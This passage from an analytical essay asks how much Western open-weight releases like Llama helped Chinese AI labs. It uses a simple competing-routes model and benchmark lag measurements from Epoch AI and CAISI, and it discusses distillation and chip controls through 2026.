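The advisory, however, accuses the six companies of distillation. Sokhansanj explains that a distiller sees only the answers a model returns to users, never its weights or source code. Calling this "model theft" makes the evidence for stolen weights look stronger than it is. The agencies describe no case in which a Chinese lab built a model from stolen weights. Theft might have replaced a missing release, but nobody can sensibly estimate the chance, and a lab that relied on it would have been taking a large risk.

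### Adding the routes together

Commey's formula for competing routes shows how much each substitute reduces the value of the others. The average wait is one year divided by the sum of the routes' yearly rates. The rates add because, over a very short period, the chance that at least one route delivers is almost exactly the sum of their separate chances.

Suppose a Chinese lab wants to match an American model. The rate is 0.5 for its own work, 0.5 for a Western open release and 0.6 for distillation. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

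| Routes available | Total rate | Average wait | Chance of success within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own work, release and distillation | 1.6 | 7.5 months | 80% |
| Own work and distillation | 1.1 | 10.9 months | 67% |
| Own work and release | 1.0 | 12 months | 63% |
| Own work only | 0.5 | 24 months | 39% |

Removing the release delays the lab by 3.4 months if it can still distil and by 12 months if it can't, so the release's value depends on what else the lab can use.

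The example also shows why traces of Llama in Chinese models can mislead. The release arrives first 31% of the time (0.5 divided by 1.6), and removing it delays the average lab by only 3.4 months. But someone who examined 100 such labs would find that about 31 had used it and might conclude that those labs couldn't have managed without it.

The delay might be smaller still, because a lab that lost the release would probably move engineers and chips to its own training. In Commey's model, the rate of success rises with effort. If the extra effort raised the success rate of the lab's own work from 0.5 to 0.7, the average wait without the release would be 9.2 months instead of 10.9, and the delay would fall to 1.7 months.

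### Routes that depend on the same models

The formula works only if the routes are independent, but open releases and distillation both depend on Western developers' frontier work. If American labs made no progress for a year, Meta would have less to publish and Chinese labs would gain less from distilling Claude.

If the American model in the example comes out a year late, and the lab has only its own work to rely on until then, the average wait rises from 7.5 months to 14, counted from the same starting date. That one delay blocks two of the three routes at once, a risk that adding up fixed rates leaves out.

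The routes can also depend on each other. If a lab's only base model is one that a Western company published, losing the release means losing distillation too. The wait in the example would then be 24 months instead of 10.9, and the release would have saved the lab more than a year. This probably describes some small Chinese companies in 2023, but it is much less likely to describe anyone who could download Qwen or DeepSeek's models in 2025.

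A single waiting time for "the model" also can't represent a lab that gets half of what it needs from distillation, which mostly supplies skills, and half from weights, which mostly supply pretraining.

Still, if the NSA, CISA and FBI are right that distillation is the core of the Chinese strategy, its rate in the example must be high. At a rate of 2 instead of 0.6, losing the open release delays the lab by less than a month, from 4 months to 4.8. Anyone who accepts the agencies' view and thinks the lab has its own base model should therefore conclude that Llama was fairly easy to replace. American companies have since tightened their defences against distillation, so changes in the gap between the two countries may give some indication of how high the rate was.

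The same arithmetic does not show that Chinese labs are self-sufficient. In the example, a lab without Llama is only a few months slower because it can learn from Claude or GPT instead. With neither route, it waits 24 months. Even 24 months may be too low an estimate for a lab working alone, because its own work also draws on published Western research and on knowing what American products can already do, as DeepSeek knew about o1 when it finished R1.

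## What the changing gap between the two countries shows

If Chinese labs had depended on Western open releases, they should have lost ground once those releases fell behind. Western releases fell behind in 2025, when Chinese companies took the lead in open models from Meta. The record of the gap between Chinese and American labs is therefore a natural experiment, though a rough one, because chip supply, distillation and the speed of American progress changed in the same years. Measurements of the gap also disagree. Published lags for two Chinese models released less than three months apart in 2026 range from under two months to about eight.

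### How Epoch AI measures the lag

Epoch AI combines each model's results on many tests into one score. It uses item response theory, a method from school examinations that uses the whole pattern of results to estimate how hard each test is and how capable each model is. GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5 scores 150.

For each day since 2023, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model available and finds the last day on which the best American model was at most one point better. The time since then is the lag. For example, 01.AI's Yi-34B scored 117 when it came out in November 2023, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The lag that day was just under eight months, because OpenAI had released the much stronger GPT-4 in March. The lag then grew by a day every day until a Chinese model first passed GPT-4 in May 2024. By then it had reached 14 months, the longest on record. The shortest lag is four months,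 and the average up to December 2025 is seven.

Small changes in the scores can change the measured lag by months. In December 2025 Epoch AI reported that no Chinese model had yet passed o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April, which made the lag about seven and a half months. The best Chinese models scored 145.3 and o3 scored 146.8, half a point outside the one-point allowance for counting models as level. In a later version of Epoch AI's index, from 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2 has 146.5 and o3 has 147.3, which would make V3.2 level with o3 when it came out on 1 December. The first American model clearly ahead of V3.2 was GPT-5, from August, so the lag on that day would be about four months.

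### Why the 2026 readings disagree

CAISI (2026), the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, evaluated DeepSeek's V4 in April 2026 and judged it to be about eight months behind the US frontier. After Kimi K3 came out in July, Axios published an article titled *China just erased America's AI lead*. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) applied several measures to K3 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and concluded that it hadn't caught up.

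| Model or period | Measure | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models, 2023–2025 | Epoch AI's index | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| Best open models, January–May 2026 | Epoch AI's index, allowing for statistical error | 4 on average (6 on a stricter rule) |
| DeepSeek V4, April 2026 | CAISI's tests | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4, April 2026 | Tests DeepSeek chose | About 2 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis's index, calculated by scaling01 | 1.2 to 1.6 (2.9 from trend lines) |
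| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Epoch AI's index, calculated by scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 (6.1 from trend lines) |

The choice of tests explains most of the disagreement over V4. CAISI's method resembles Epoch AI's. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

CAISI then rescales the abilities so that every 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

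V4 looked much closer to Opus 4.6 on public tests than on private ones. It scored 90% on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, against 91% for Opus 4.6, and it beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On a non-public set of abstract puzzles, V4 scored 46% and Opus 4.6 scored 63%. Epoch AI mentions the same pattern among open models generally, and suggests that their developers work harder at improving scores on public tests.

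CAISI belongs to the department that runs the chip controls, so it isn't a disinterested judge. However, it chose its tests before seeing the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score, so a badly configured copy of V4 is unlikely to explain its findings.

Ratings of K3 also differ because each index tests a different mix of skills. According to scaling01, agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of Artificial Analysis's index, and K3 is strong at both. Epoch AI's index includes FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, on which K3 did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model. Moonshot's own list of 35 tests contained hardly any serious math. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

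All the figures in the table measure how long ago American models were at the current Chinese level. The gap can also be measured by how long Chinese labs will take to reach the current American level, which gives a larger number if American labs are pulling away. scaling01 projected that Moonshot and Z.ai would need nearly nine months to match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, and that the trend for Chinese models as a whole implied 11 months.

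The measures also date models by when they were released. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from February, weeks before the company announced it. If American companies hold their best models back for longer, the measured lag shrinks even though Chinese labs have made no extra progress.

Some reports measure the gap in performance rather than time. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%, the lowest on record. Such a percentage can't be converted into months without knowing which tests produced it, since V4 was one point behind Opus 4.6 on one CAISI test and 17 points behind on another.

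### Before Llama, and while Llama led

Epoch AI's scores start in January 2023, a month before Meta released the first LLaMA, so there is no comparable figure for earlier years. The best evidence for that period is that Chinese groups were still more than two years behind GPT-3 in late 2022. The lag shrank after February 2023, as it would have if Llama had helped a great deal, but the surge in Chinese spending after ChatGPT could also explain this. Even with two generations of Llama available, Chinese labs took 14 months to match GPT-4.

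The scores from 2023 and 2024 are more informative. If the leading Chinese labs had depended on Meta's weights, their models should have risen to about Llama's level after each release and stayed there until the next. If the labs were mainly relying on their own training, their models should have passed Llama at a time set by their own progress.

Llama 2 70B, released in July 2023, scored 113. Alibaba's Qwen-14B scored 112 in September with less than a third of the training compute, and Yi-34B reached 117 in November with about three-quarters of it. The margins of error overlap, and some of the Chinese models' advantage may come from tuning to public tests, but these labs clearly weren't limited to Llama's level.

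In May 2024, when a Chinese model passed GPT-4's score of 126, Llama 3 70B was the best model Meta had published. It scored about 119, and even the top of its error range was below GPT-4. Mistral's open Mixtral 8x22B scored 121. Meta didn't release its 405-billion-parameter model until July. A Chinese lab that started from Western weights would therefore have had to add a lot of its own training to pass GPT-4 that May.

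This is good evidence that Chinese labs didn't reach GPT-4's level just by downloading open weights. It is weaker evidence on how much recipes and designs helped, which Chinese labs were copying from Llama throughout 2023. Meta's published choices could have sped up the labs' work even if the labs later passed Meta's models.

### After Chinese open models took the lead

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, scored 133, about the same as DeepSeek's V3 from the previous December and well below R1's 139. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August, scored 140, but Alibaba's Qwen3 had reached 145 in July. Epoch AI lists Meta's next flagship, Muse Spark of April 2026, as available only through paid access, without published weights.

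Developers also moved to Chinese models, according to a Stanford study of Hugging Face summarised in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. In September 2025, Qwen overtook Llama as the most downloaded family of language models, and 63% of new fine-tuned models were based on Chinese ones. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, 22 releases from five Chinese labs ranked above the best open American model.

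The three views make different predictions for this period:

- If Western weights were standing in for scarce chips, Chinese labs had lost a useful supply just as the chip rules were tightest, and the lag should have grown.
- If the releases had never mattered much, the lag should have carried on as before.
- If closed American models were the main source, the lag should also have carried on, because labs could still distil from them.

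The lag did not grow much. Epoch AI found that the best open models trailed closed ones by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The lag was four months in the first five months of 2026, and by then the best open models were Chinese. CAISI's charts show American models leading Chinese ones by roughly eight months over time, and V4 fits that trend.

This result counts against the claim that Chinese labs needed a continuing supply of Western weights. It fits better with a broader version of the chip argument, in which open weights still save compute but now come from DeepSeek and Alibaba. The Stanford study also found that competition from open models had pushed Baidu, whose chief executive used to argue for closed models, to release open models of its own in June 2025. Chinese labs could have kept benefiting from open models after Western developers no longer led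 in releasing them.

### November 2026

By late 2026 American companies had made it harder for Chinese labs to collect answers from their models for distillation. If distillation was the core of the Chinese strategy, as the American security agencies say, Chinese labs' progress should then have slowed.

Early reports suggest that at least one Chinese lab has been delayed. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites two people familiar with Z.ai, who said the company had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month but missed the date. One of them blamed part of the delay on improved safeguards against distillation, and said the new American rule on renting chips abroad could push the launch to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

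The chip rule took effect only on 19 November, so it probably didn't cause the original delay. But this is one anonymous account of one model. GLM-5.5 has roughly three trillion weights, four times as many as its predecessor, and a training run that much larger could easily have gone wrong for other reasons. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights and, according to the company, matches models with two to three trillion. If that is true, the safeguards haven't stopped Z.ai from improving its models.

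Moonshot reportedly switched to distilling Google and Meta models after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). That would reduce the effect of any one company's defences, which fits the earlier arithmetic about competing routes.

Moonshot also expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. Longer intervals increase the average lag even when each new model is just as close to the frontier at launch. For example, if American progress is steady and every Moonshot flagship matches a five-month-old American model at launch, a six-month interval would let the lag grow from five months to 11 before the next launch, for an average of eight. With a 12-month interval, the lag would grow to 17 months and average 11.

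The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* is even more pessimistic, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned on 27 November of a projected lag of up to nine months. A nine-month lag would be ordinary by past standards, well inside Epoch AI's range of four to 14 months and one month more than CAISI measured in April. It sounds dramatic because people are comparing it with the shortest estimates of K3's lag.

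### The case that releases helped early and then stopped mattering

Meinhardt and colleagues observe that many Chinese labs began with Llama and that the best ones then moved on from it. This suggests a fourth interpretation of this record, in which Western releases sped Chinese labs up in 2023, when they were learning to train modern models, but had little effect after about 2024.

This view explains more of the evidence than the alternatives. It accounts for the Llama-like designs of Yi, Baichuan 2 and the first DeepSeek model, and for the lack of known Llama weights in the leading models since. It also fits the timing, since DeepSeek dropped the conventional design in May 2024, 15 months after the first LLaMA, and R1 was ahead of every open Western model within two years of LLaMA's release. Finally, it explains why Llama 4's poor performance did not visibly harm Chinese labs.

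Open weights help a lab only until its own models are as good. Meta's best open model was already behind the best Chinese one by May 2024.

People who worry about the gap today seem to agree that open releases were not a main factor in the later years. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States. Under the second part it lists smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning researchers, and Chinese engineers' use of American models as assistants, but not open releases.

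### Does the record support it?

The steady lag after 2024 is good evidence that Chinese labs didn't need new Western weights to keep pace. It can't show that they would have come this far without the older weights, because the early advantage those gave them could have lasted.

Suppose that without Llama, Chinese labs would have started four months later and then improved at the same speed. Their average lag would have been 11 months instead of seven every year from 2023 on. Because the actual lag stayed at about seven months, someone could conclude that Llama had stopped mattering, even though Chinese labs were still four months ahead of where they would have been without it.

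The head start could also have faded. If the lag depends mainly on how much compute a lab has and how quickly it learns from the leader, a lab that started late would gradually catch up to where an earlier start would have put it. A lab that began four months behind that position and made up half of the remaining gap each year would be two months behind after one year and one month behind after two.

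Lambert reports that newcomers needed about six months to approach the best open models. This suggests that the benefit of early Western releases faded, since a start-up with no history in 2023 could still catch up. But those newcomers learned from DeepSeek's releases, and DeepSeek itself had started with a conventional open design. Engineers and investors who gained confidence from the first Llama-like models also stayed in the industry. The early help probably faded for individual companies and lasted somewhat longer for the country as a whole, though nobody has measured either effect.

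The pace of American progress is a bigger problem for the natural experiment. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best American models of June 2024, scored 130, a gain of four points in 15 months. GPT-5 scored 20 points higher in August 2025, less than 14 months later. A one-point gap therefore equaled almost four months of lag in the slow period and about three weeks in the fast one.

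Yi-34B was nearly nine points behind GPT-4 in November 2023, and in early 2026 the best open models were on average eight points behind the best closed ones. If a point means the same at both ends of the scale, Chinese models were about as far behind as they were in 2023, and the lag in months fell mostly because American models were improving faster than before. The shorter lags of 2025 and 2026 are therefore weak evidence that Chinese labs had found a better source of help or no longer needed one.

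Smuggled and rented chips also became much more important in 2024 and 2025, which could have hidden the effect of losing Western weights. According to the agencies, large-scale distillation began in late 2024, just as Llama's influence was fading. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributes the narrowing gap to unauthorised distillation. If Anthropic is right, Chinese labs may have replaced one American source with another, and the record would look the same as if they had become independent.

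scaling01 noticed that on Artificial Analysis's index Chinese labs have improved faster than American ones since about August to October 2025, and suggested several causes besides distillation. Following is easier than leading, because the leader shows which directions work. The index tests skills that are easy to train for. The two Chinese labs with the steepest trends may also just have been the ones whose gambles paid off. None of these explanations involves Western open weights.

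### American companies on Chinese models

American and Chinese labs now borrow from each other. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers are building products on Chinese open models. According to The Decoder, Meta bought Manus, a start-up whose AI agents run on Chinese open models. Nvidia distilled much of its Nemotron family from Chinese models. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, thinks the American strategy of focusing on frontier models could be losing ground to China's cheaper, open models.

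These companies can clearly train their own models, and probably used Chinese ones to save money or time. A Chinese company that fine-tuned Llama in 2023 may have been in the same position, so how much it would have lost without Llama depends on what it would have done instead.

American companies usually had better alternatives to Chinese models than Chinese companies had to Llama. A company in California that couldn't use Qwen in late 2025 could have downloaded gpt-oss-120b, which scored about five points lower, or paid for a stronger closed model. A Chinese start-up in the spring of 2023 had far fewer alternatives to Llama. American borrowing is a fair answer to the charge that Chinese companies did something unusual, but it doesn't show that they could have done without Llama as easily as American companies could have done without Qwen.

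Each country's releases have also influenced the other's. OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open language models in almost six years, in August 2025, and the Stanford researchers see the release as a direct response to Chinese competition. A year later the American agencies named gpt-oss-20b among the models that the Chinese lab Moonshot had distilled.
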